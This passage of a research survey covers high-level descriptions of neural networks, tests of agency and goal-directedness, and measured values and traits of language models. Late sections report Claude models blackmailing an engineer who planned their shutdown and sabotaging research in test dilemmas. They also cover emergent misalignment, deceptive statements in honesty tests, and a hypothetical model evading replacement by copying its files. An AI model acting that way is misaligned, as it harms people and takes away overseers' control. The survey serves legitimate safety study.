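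### Variables that many parts carry

The criteria so far start with a proposed description and test it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start with the system and ask which variables every adequate description would have to contain. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them, as a gambler might explain a series of rolls by the bias of the die. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

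- *Mediation:* once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- *Redundancy:* each part alone is enough to determine Λ.

Suppose s, a and b are three independent coin tosses, with X₁ = (s, a) and X₂ = (s, b). Then s is a natural latent, because X₁ and X₂ both contain it and share nothing else. The pair (s, a) satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because X₂ contains no information about a. A constant satisfies redundancy but not mediation.

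Two observers who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ may explain the connection between the parts with very different latent variables, even if both variables satisfy mediation. The main theorem is that the first observer's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whichever variable the second chose, if and only if the first's is natural.

The proof starts from the case where her variable is natural. Each part then determines it, so it is information the parts share. His variable contains all the information they share, so it must determine hers. Conversely, if her variable is a function of whatever latent variable he chooses, it must be a function of X₁, which he could choose because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. It must also be a function of X₂ for the same reason. Each part therefore determines her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

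The theorem also has an approximate form. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities usually match unless the bias is close to one half. If every bias is equally likely at the start, seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most about 0.12 bits.

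Temperature is roughly a natural latent for a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable region is enough to estimate it, and given the temperature, the molecules in distant regions are nearly independent. Similarly, if one component of a system hardly changes while everything else mixes quickly, that component is a natural latent between the system's early and late states. This is one reason slow variables often make good high-level descriptions.

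In a network, the two parts could be the activations at two distant positions in a text, and the language of the text might be a natural latent between them. To test this, a researcher would measure how well each part determines the language and how much information the parts still share once the language is known.

A natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value those functions share. If X₂ contained a copy of s that was wrong 10% of the time, knowing X₂ would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about s, so s would no longer be close to natural.

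The observers also have to agree on how to divide the system into parts, and this division can itself be gerrymandered. In the lookup-table construction, each of the two new coordinates identifies the input. If we treat those coordinates as the parts, the input's number is a natural latent. Parts such as separate layers or positions in the text are safer, because nobody chose them to suit the conclusion.

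Finally, the theorem is about prediction. Redundancy makes a variable easy to detect but can make it harder to change, because altering one copy may leave the others intact. A natural latent is a good candidate for a high-level variable, but researchers still have to test the effects of intervening on it.

### Choosing among rival descriptions

When several algorithms pass the same tests, as they did in the small XOR networks, a researcher needs to know whether they are really different. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, "compare both pairs" and "compare the left pair, then do the rest" are different interpretations of the equality network, because a network could compute the left comparison in an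 early layer without computing the right one separately. Such a network would implement only the second, less detailed algorithm.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of a model by changing components that don't contribute to the behaviour in question. They then check whether the model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of a second model. Representations are close if a linear map can turn one set into the other. The two models score 1, meaning they are fully congruent, if the first model's own variants are closer about half the time, and 0 if they are always closer.

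Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects broad similarity.

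They then compared language models on indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found that Pythia models of different sizes solve this task one way and GPT-2 models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If this pattern holds reliably, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one many times larger. There were exceptions. For example, one small Pythia model had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 Medium, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

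The method shows whether two models share an interpretation, but it doesn't identify that interpretation or show whether a given account of it is right. It also relies on knowing which components can safely change, so a mistake about the left-out parts would carry over into the comparison. The allowed maps still need to be limited. If every map is allowed, a network's input-output behaviour alone counts as an interpretation that every network with that behaviour implements, and equivalence then gives no information about how the networks work.

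Sun and Toneva also find that a more abstract interpretation has a larger and more varied set of implementations, so similarity between two models' representations is weaker evidence that the models share that interpretation. They define interpretations relative to a chosen level of description because they found that a definition without one gives pathological results.

### What depends on the user's purpose

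Once a researcher has stated the map, the interventions, the inputs and the measure of error, it is a matter of fact whether a description passes. Experiments can settle whether the left-out neurons matter, whether a random network scores just as well, whether the description succeeds on a given set of new inputs, and whether it still holds after a given course of training. Once the parts and their joint probabilities are fixed, it is also a matter of fact whether a variable is a natural latent.

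Simplicity is only partly objective. People can agree on the length of a map once they have agreed on a language for writing it, but they may disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description. Dennett accepts this for patterns in general. Two observers may describe the same data with different patterns, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions. Both patterns can be real, and the better choice depends on how much errors matter to each observer.

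The user's purpose also determines which tests matter. An operator who runs a fixed model on one kind of request needs a description that holds for those requests. A developer who plans to retrain the model needs one that will still hold after training, and someone guarding against misuse needs one that also covers the rare inputs an attacker would look for. Geiger and colleagues concede that for one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to ask for more than an accurate causal map, however complicated. A lookup table could meet that standard, but it fails on inputs outside the table. That failure matters only to people who need answers about those inputs, which includes almost everyone who relies on a deployed model.

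## When a system counts as an agent at a given level of description

The tests in the last section were designed for algorithms, but people more often describe AI systems as agents. When a programmer says that a coding assistant wants the unit tests to pass, the programmer is choosing high-level variables to predict what it will do, as a researcher does by saying that a network compares two pairs of objects. Goals are even easier to fit to a system than algorithms are, because we can attribute a goal to almost anything, even by saying that a stone "wants" to stay where it is.

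### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting a system's behavior by assuming that it is rational, working out which beliefs and desires it should have in its situation, and expecting it to do whatever would best satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. He called this the intentional stance. For example, a player can predict a chess program's move without knowing how the program searches. The player assumes that it wants to win and knows the position, then looks for its best move. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

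Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets an observer guess the third. If a dog wants food and knows there is some on the table, we can guess where it will go. An observer who knows only the actions can explain them with many different combinations of beliefs and desires. For any record of behaviour, we can write a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are) that gives 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. Even a stone perfectly maximises such a function, which is only a lookup table of past behaviour.

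A constant utility function, which scores every outcome the same, also fits any behaviour. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that whatever a system does is optimal if it is indifferent to all outcomes. This description never makes a false prediction, because it is compatible with every possible behaviour.

### Systems that would act differently in a different world

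*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) avoids empty descriptions by defining agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

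A thermostat that turns on a heater below 20°C looks like an agent that wants a warm room. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room instead. The thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, which would make the room colder. Compare this with a controller that experiments after every change and keeps whichever rule holds the room closest to 20°C:

| Intervention | Thermostat | Learning controller |
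|---|---|---|
| Open a window in winter | Turns the heater on | Turns the heater on |
| Reverse the heater | Keeps its rule | Learns the opposite rule |
| Reverse the heater and score all temperatures equally | Keeps its rule | Has no reason to change its rule |

Reversing the heater distinguishes an agent from a fixed rule because it changes what the action leads to. Opening a window does not, since a fixed rule can also respond to temperature. The last row helps identify the controller's goal. Once temperature no longer affects the controller's score, its behavior no longer depends on how the heater works, so the heater was only a means.

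Kenton and colleagues represent these experiments by pairing each variable in a causal model with a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on its causes. A decision's mechanism is its policy. The researcher changes one mechanism and checks whether a given policy changes in response, while holding all the other mechanisms fixed.

In their main example, a mouse chooses to go left or right on ice. It slips and goes the other way with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Aiming right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and aiming left with probability 0.3. If the chance of slipping rises to 0.75, these probabilities swap, so a mouse that knows about the change should aim left, while a mouse with only a habit of turning right would still aim right.

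Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. Designers who knew about the reversed heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement learning system (one that learns from rewards) as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

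The same test can show whether a system's influence on people is goal-directed or accidental. Earlier researchers had proposed rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. But developers usually train such user models on past clicks. Kenton and colleagues argue that if people began to react differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. A system that adapts in this way to how it influences people has goal-directed influence on them, so the proposed design may not be safe.

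The test is harder to apply to language models. Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, but the model can still respond to text about how the world works. Suppose a user writes that the delete command now moves files to an archive, and the model starts to use it more freely. If we treat the message as an ordinary input, the model has one fixed policy that covers both situations. If we treat it as information about a changed mechanism, the model has adapted its policy and passes the test. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises the general objection that one can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the method identifies an agent only in the version that has them.

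Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the method's output also depends on the choice of variables. If a researcher left the controller's score out of the model, the method would label the room temperature as the controller's goal.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

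A goal alone doesn't imply definite behaviour, because an agent may pursue it well or badly. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore use the most random policy that achieves it, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(d) = exp(β · E[U | d]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′]),

where E[U | d] is the expected utility of option d given what the system observes, and the sum runs over all the options d′. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes more likely. With n options, the score is

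MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(D) − log(1/n)],

where D is the option that the system actually chose. For a series of decisions, these terms are added up.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The formula fits best when β is log 2, which also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away gets the same score, because β can be negative and the score measures how unlikely it is that the result is an accident.

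Multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. If the goal is unknown, a researcher can choose some target variables and search for the utility function over them that best predicts the system's behavior.

MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world where an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff while gusts of wind push it towards the edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time:

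| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of purpose, because more policies would reach it. But the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the reward it was optimising. An observer who inferred its aim from its behaviour would reasonably conclude that the agent wanted only those squares, and might be wrong about what it would do if something blocked them. In the first row, the search did slightly worse than the actual reward, because it can miss the best utility function.

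The score depends heavily on the target variables. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the target variables are its own actions, so the objection about empty descriptions applies here too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. A system can also get a low score because the target variables leave out the one its behavior is directed towards.

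MEG also covers only the situations the system normally encounters. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening to change those situations, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from others that merely coincide with them. A claim about an agent's goals needs evidence from both normal and changed situations if people intend to rely on it in unfamiliar conditions.

### When several components form one agent

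Agency can also appear at one level of description but not at the level below. In actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design, the critic estimates the reward R that each action would bring, and the actor chooses an action. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², which is highest when the estimate is correct. The system as a whole seems to have the goal of maximising R, although neither part does.

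This matters for safety analysis. Kenton and colleagues describe a plausible diagram of the system in which only the critic is an agent. A standard analysis of that diagram wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world. They suggest that a coarser model with a single reward-seeking agent is also accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove this using causal abstraction.

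Their condition extends the commuting condition to policies that respond to one another. The researcher intervenes on mechanisms and compares the two levels once the policies have settled. If the policies can settle in several ways, the two levels must allow the same set of outcomes.

Suppose action a brings a reward of 3 and action b a reward of 5. If the critic's estimates are accurate, the actor chooses b. If we then raise the reward for a to 7, the critic revises its estimate and the actor switches to a. The high-level model, a single agent that chooses the action with the highest reward, predicts the same choices. For these interventions, we can ignore the separate roles of the actor and critic. If we interfered with the critic alone, by making it overestimate b, the single-agent model would stop applying unless it included a counterpart to that change.

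Jørgensen and colleagues call a variable an agent if, for some utility function, its policy is a best response whatever the other mechanisms are. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, to exclude agents that have constant utility functions and never react to anything.

They then prove that a high-level variable is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold: every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, the variable's low-level parts all follow rules that never respond to changes in other mechanisms, and the coarse-graining keeps different values of the variable's inputs distinct. Roughly, combining fixed rules does not produce a policy that adapts.

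The thermostat example shows why the inputs must stay distinct. Suppose the thermostat turns the heater on below 15°C, but our high-level description records only whether the room is below 20°C. In mild weather, most readings below 20°C are also above 15°C, so the heater is usually off when the room is recorded as below 20°C. In a cold winter, it is usually on. The thermostat seems to change its policy in response to the climate, although its rule is the same. A description of a network that merges many activations into one input can create the same appearance. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about a frozen network unless the researcher has checked which activations the description merges.

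To see whether countries can be treated as agents, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five of them with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country vote on its level of pollution, q, and each has the utility a·q − b·q² − d·Q², where Q is the world total and a, b and d vary from person to person. The high-level model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose utility has the same form, with national values A, B and D. Setting the derivative of that utility to zero gives

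q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q.

Two ratios per country, A/B and D/B, are then enough to predict its pollution, in place of three numbers for every citizen. The researchers reduced individual citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate these interventions into changes in A/B. They compared the model's errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the levels from before the intervention:

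| Voting method | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median preference wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the first two methods, a country behaves much like a single agent with stable preferences. When a random citizen decides, treating the country as a single agent works slightly worse than ignoring the intervention, presumably because the outcome depends on who is chosen. This contrast suggests that the flexible translation did not make the agent-level description fit every case. But the translation still takes the change in every citizen's preferences as input, so predicting the effect of a particular tax requires some information about the citizens.

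### What capable agents must know about the world

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that performs close to optimally across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In 2025, they and two colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals requiring several steps must have learned a model that predicts the results of its actions. The more reliable the agent is, or the longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate this model must be.

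Suppose, for example, that a mouse can take a path that leads to cheese with some probability, or press a lever that delivers cheese with a probability we control. We raise the lever's probability until the mouse switches to it. If an optimal mouse switches at 0.7, we can infer from its behaviour that the path succeeds 70% of the time. With enough choices of this kind, we could reconstruct the probabilities that matter to the mouse, or approximate them if the mouse is only nearly optimal.

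The theorems therefore let researchers recover a world model from an agent's choices alone. Two networks that make the same choices in every case would yield the same world model, even if one used a compact internal map and the other an enormous table. A researcher who wants to find out which activations represent the path, or whether changing them would change the mouse's expectations, still needs an alignment map and risks contriving one. The theorems also take the agent's goal as given, so they don't help identify an unfamiliar system's goal. They apply only to agents that are competent across the required range of environments or goals, and researchers would have to establish that competence separately for a language model.

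### Ascribing beliefs to language models

List defends agent-level descriptions of AI systems but changes the role of Dennett's criterion. For Dennett, being usefully predictable from the intentional stance is what makes something an intentional system. List treats this predictability only as evidence, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but does not constitute it. If the best explanation of a system refers to its beliefs and goals, we have good reason to think it really has them.

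List applies this to free will, which he takes to require intentional agency, alternative possibilities and control over one's actions. Control means that the system's goals and beliefs are the difference-making causes of what it does. He argues that a deterministic program can have alternative possibilities at the level of agency. The same beliefs and goals may be compatible with several exact states of the machine that lead to different actions, so a description in terms of beliefs and goals leaves the next action open even when the complete state determines it.

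List does not want to attribute free will to thermostats or simple chess computers. We can describe such a computer as a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choices, and he thinks this explains its behaviour equally well. He would ascribe agency of the relevant kind only when doing so explains clearly more than the alternatives, and he suggests this may be true of AI systems too complex for any other explanation to be feasible. He leaves open whether current systems qualify.

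The evidence for agency therefore depends on which competing explanations people have found. For a language model, the competing explanation is often an algorithm rather than a list of every activation. For example, Haiku's "can't answer" circuit explained a mistake that the description "honest" could not. As researchers find more such algorithms, some agent-level explanations, though perhaps not all, may become unnecessary.

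Smith and colleagues also take the intentional stance towards language models and find it useful in everyday work. A programmer who notices that Google's Gemini "thinks" a project uses one software tool when the project actually uses another can correct the prompt and get better results. But they find it hard to identify particular beliefs. A deception detector needs examples in which a model says something it believes is false, and they argue that researchers often can't tell whether an example qualifies.

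Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a test of honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that all the documents were secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. When asked who would most likely write prompts like those in MASK, it often answered that it would be an AI safety researcher or an engineer. The false statement looks more like a line in a story than an attempt to deceive anyone.

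In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen. Gemini then said that it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. They think it more likely that the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself than that Gemini was lying, even though it gives its real name in other conversations. Telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character after a MASK prompt, but rarely did so after the Qwen prompt. They doubt that Gemini was only obeying the system prompt, because asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

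A model may say something false because it is lying, playing a part or mistaken, and its words alone may not show which. Belief is still a useful variable, because we can use it to predict something that a record of Gemini's earlier false statements would not. If we know whether Gemini believes it has an identity or is performing one, we can predict how it will respond when someone tells it to stop role-playing. But a claim about what Gemini believes has to specify the context, since a single sentence in the prompt can change the belief.

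Smith and colleagues explain why language models are harder to interpret in this way than animals. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. Nobody has a comparable list of drives for a language model, so both its goals and its beliefs are uncertain. In an ordinary conversation, a model's only actions are its statements, so when two of them conflict, an observer has no other behaviour to use in judging which one the model believes.

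The cause of an action may be unclear even when its effect is clear. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining leads to playing in the garden. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it carries on in the same way, that is evidence for habit. The equivalent test for a language model is to vary the information it is given about its audience and see whether its statements change accordingly.

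They also suggest studying models that act through software tools, because the models' actions can contradict their words. Suppose an assistant says a backup is complete, but makes another copy before deleting the original files. If it does not usually make extra copies, the second copy is some evidence that it did not believe its own report.

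## How well values and character traits predict and steer deployed models

Developers and users often say that a model values human life or that it is honest. Each statement is a hypothesis about a higher-level variable. If the hypothesis is right, the variable should predict behaviour that wasn't used to measure it, and changing the variable should change behaviour as the statement implies. Researchers have mostly tested values by prediction and traits by intervention.

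### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure the values of 23 chat models from their stated choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed each model pairs of them. The model had to answer "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. They usually repeated each question ten times and also swapped the order of the two outcomes.

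They then fitted a utility function that gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

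This utility function could have failed to predict the models' choices, unlike one that assigns 1 to whatever a system did. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the function has only 1,000 adjustable numbers, and Mazeika and colleagues tested it on choices they had not used to fit it. It was more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results.

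Mazeika and colleagues put the utility function to a harder test by checking whether it predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting the models would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the function captures more than a habit of answering "A" or "B". But a model might name the most famous painting in both formats, and always guessing the most famous one might predict its answers just as well. The test also covers only what models say they would do.

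The study's best-known result is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. The researchers inferred this from the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, which they fitted to the utility of N lives for each nationality. If two nationalities have the same a and their values of b differ by a ln 10, ten lives of one are worth one life of the other. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. "GPT-4o values all lives equally" might therefore predict its answer to the direct question, while the fitted curves predict its choices across many pairs. No one has shown that either predicts how the model would divide medical supplies between two countries, the kind of decision where the preference would matter.

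### Wording, order and role

If a utility function describes a model's values, the wording of a question should make little difference to the model's choice. Each wording is a realiser of the same choice, in the sense used in earlier sections. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request and replacing "A" and "B" with other labels. They also placed the questions after long, unrelated programming tasks. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these changes. However, the correlation over many outcomes can be high even if the model's preferences between outcomes of similar value reverse.

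The order of the options did matter for close choices. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format forbids a tie. They support this with the finding that averaging over both orders made the utility function fit much better.

Averaging over the two option orders also hides the effect of order. If a model always answers "A" for a certain pair, it chooses x every time in one order and never in the other. The fitted function gives x a probability of 50%, which is wrong for both prompts. A deployed model sees the options in only one order, so an operator predicting a close choice needs to know the order as well as the utilities.

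Changing the model's role has a much larger effect. The researchers told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and measured its preferences again. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One sentence in the prompt can therefore replace most of the values that the function describes, so an operator who gives a model a new character can't rely on values measured in the default assistant.

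Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's values. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model answer each question as six people with profiles drawn from US census data. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the assembly's votes. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political preferences became less one-sided.

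The test questions were new pairs drawn from the same 373 outcomes as the training questions. Each outcome had appeared in about 55 training comparisons on average, so the 90.6% is weak evidence about outcomes the model had never compared. On open questions, the share of answers that named the highest-utility option was low both before training (36.6%) and after it (30.0%). In a model of this size, changing the stated preferences gives limited control over its answers to open questions.

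### Whether errors look like the pursuit of a wrong goal

A model with a consistent but mistaken goal should fail in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether capable models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving incoherently. They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

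error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so difficulty could have explained this. To check this, they split the attempts at each science question and programming task into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was substantially higher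 in the longer one.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than smaller models' on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved more at heading for the right point than at following a steady path to it.

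A rise in error-incoherence does not by itself mean that a model has become more erratic. For the programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which automated checks the model's code passed. If the model passes a check in a fraction p of its attempts, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore p. When the model passes a check 90% of the time, most of its error is variance because a model that usually passes a check cannot be failing it consistently. A model can improve on a task with many checks without this effect if it goes from always failing some of them to always passing them. Even so, the comparison between attempts with similar accuracy is more convincing.

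Bias and variance are also imperfect signs of goals. A model that gives the same wrong answer about a molecule every time has a large bias, but the cause is probably a misconception rather than an unwanted aim. A model that was trying to avoid replacement might plead with an engineer in one run and copy its files in another, so its outputs would vary even though its aim stayed the same. To detect the aim, a researcher would have to classify both actions as attempts to avoid replacement, and the result would depend on that classification.

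Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that training on such tasks rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore evidence against explaining ordinary errors by hidden goals, but don't rule out that training has reinforced a wrong goal. The models they tested are also from 2025 and well behind today's best.

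Much of the incoherence depends on how people use a model. The researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, the incoherence is 75%. Averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.075 and the incoherence to 43%. This works for exam questions but rarely for actions, because an action such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

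A trait can be a useful higher-level variable even when a model's behavior varies randomly between runs, because Robertson's definition of autonomy allows for causes that only make an effect more likely. Such a trait could predict quite well how often a model takes an action over a thousand runs, but it would poorly predict what the model does in any single run.

### Steering a trait with a persona vector

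Researchers can also change a trait directly inside a network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, explains a method called persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues developed. The method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. An automatic procedure produces one set of responses that show the trait and another set that do not, and records the activations for both. The persona vector v is the difference between the two averages:

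v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Researchers can use v, like other directions, to steer and monitor a model. Adding a multiple of v strengthens the trait and subtracting one suppresses it, so subtraction could help when further training has introduced an unwanted trait.

A persona vector v can therefore be used to test both prediction and steering. If the trait is a good higher-level variable, the reading along v should predict new behaviour, and a change along v should produce the matching behaviour. The textbook also describes a study of the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology, in which people could adjust several traits by combining vectors, with one vector for each end of each dimension. This matters because separate variables should be separately adjustable. If making a model more outgoing always made it less careful,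 the two traits would not be independent controls.

A persona vector that changes a model's conduct may be mediocre for monitoring it, since Sadeghi and Becker found that differences between averages were good for steering but were not the best detectors. Successful steering also does not establish that the model's ordinary behaviour depends on v, as illustrated by the feature that could force Gemma to decline questions.

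Extracting a trait vector from examples in which the model was instructed to display the trait can also cause a problem. A model told to act cruelly may be playing a cruel character, so the vector could represent that performance and miss cruelty that arises in other ways. A good test would measure how well the vector predicts harmful conduct that nobody asked for and compare its predictions with those of a simple classifier trained on the model's text.

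### Broad changes from narrow training

The most striking evidence that traits cause behavior comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes how a model behaves in unrelated conversations. Jan Betley and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model did not give such answers.

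Their most informative control also used insecure code, but the users in these examples asked for it for a computer security class. This training did not produce the broad change. Someone who looked only at the code would have expected similar results from both training sets. The difference makes sense if the first set teaches the model to play a malicious character and the second teaches it to help with a lesson.

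OpenAI researchers then found a feature in affected models that responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made an affected model behave better. This is evidence that the narrow training changes broad behaviour partly through a variable resembling a persona.

The trait explains the direction of the change better than the size. Even on questions chosen to reveal the problem, only about one in five answers was misaligned, so describing the model as malicious would poorly predict its next reply. The description also leaves out what determines which questions bring out the trait.

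### Assistants as selected characters

One explanation for these broad changes is that a language model learns to produce many characters from its original training text, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this account to explain why Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, the model works as an agent at a company and discovers that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. In other tests, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

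Claude Sonnet 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in the dilemmas the model fell back on what it had learned before that training, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as AIs in such stories often do. If so, weakening its link to the Claude character should make misaligned actions more common. When they gave the AI in the research-sabotage test other names, chosen at random, the rate of misaligned actions rose significantly. The rate was already quite high under the name Claude, so the character alone did not ensure good conduct.

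The account also implies that changing how a model expects AIs to behave should change how it behaves. The researchers trained a model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The misalignment rate fell significantly, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail or the other situations in the tests. In a larger experiment, they combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

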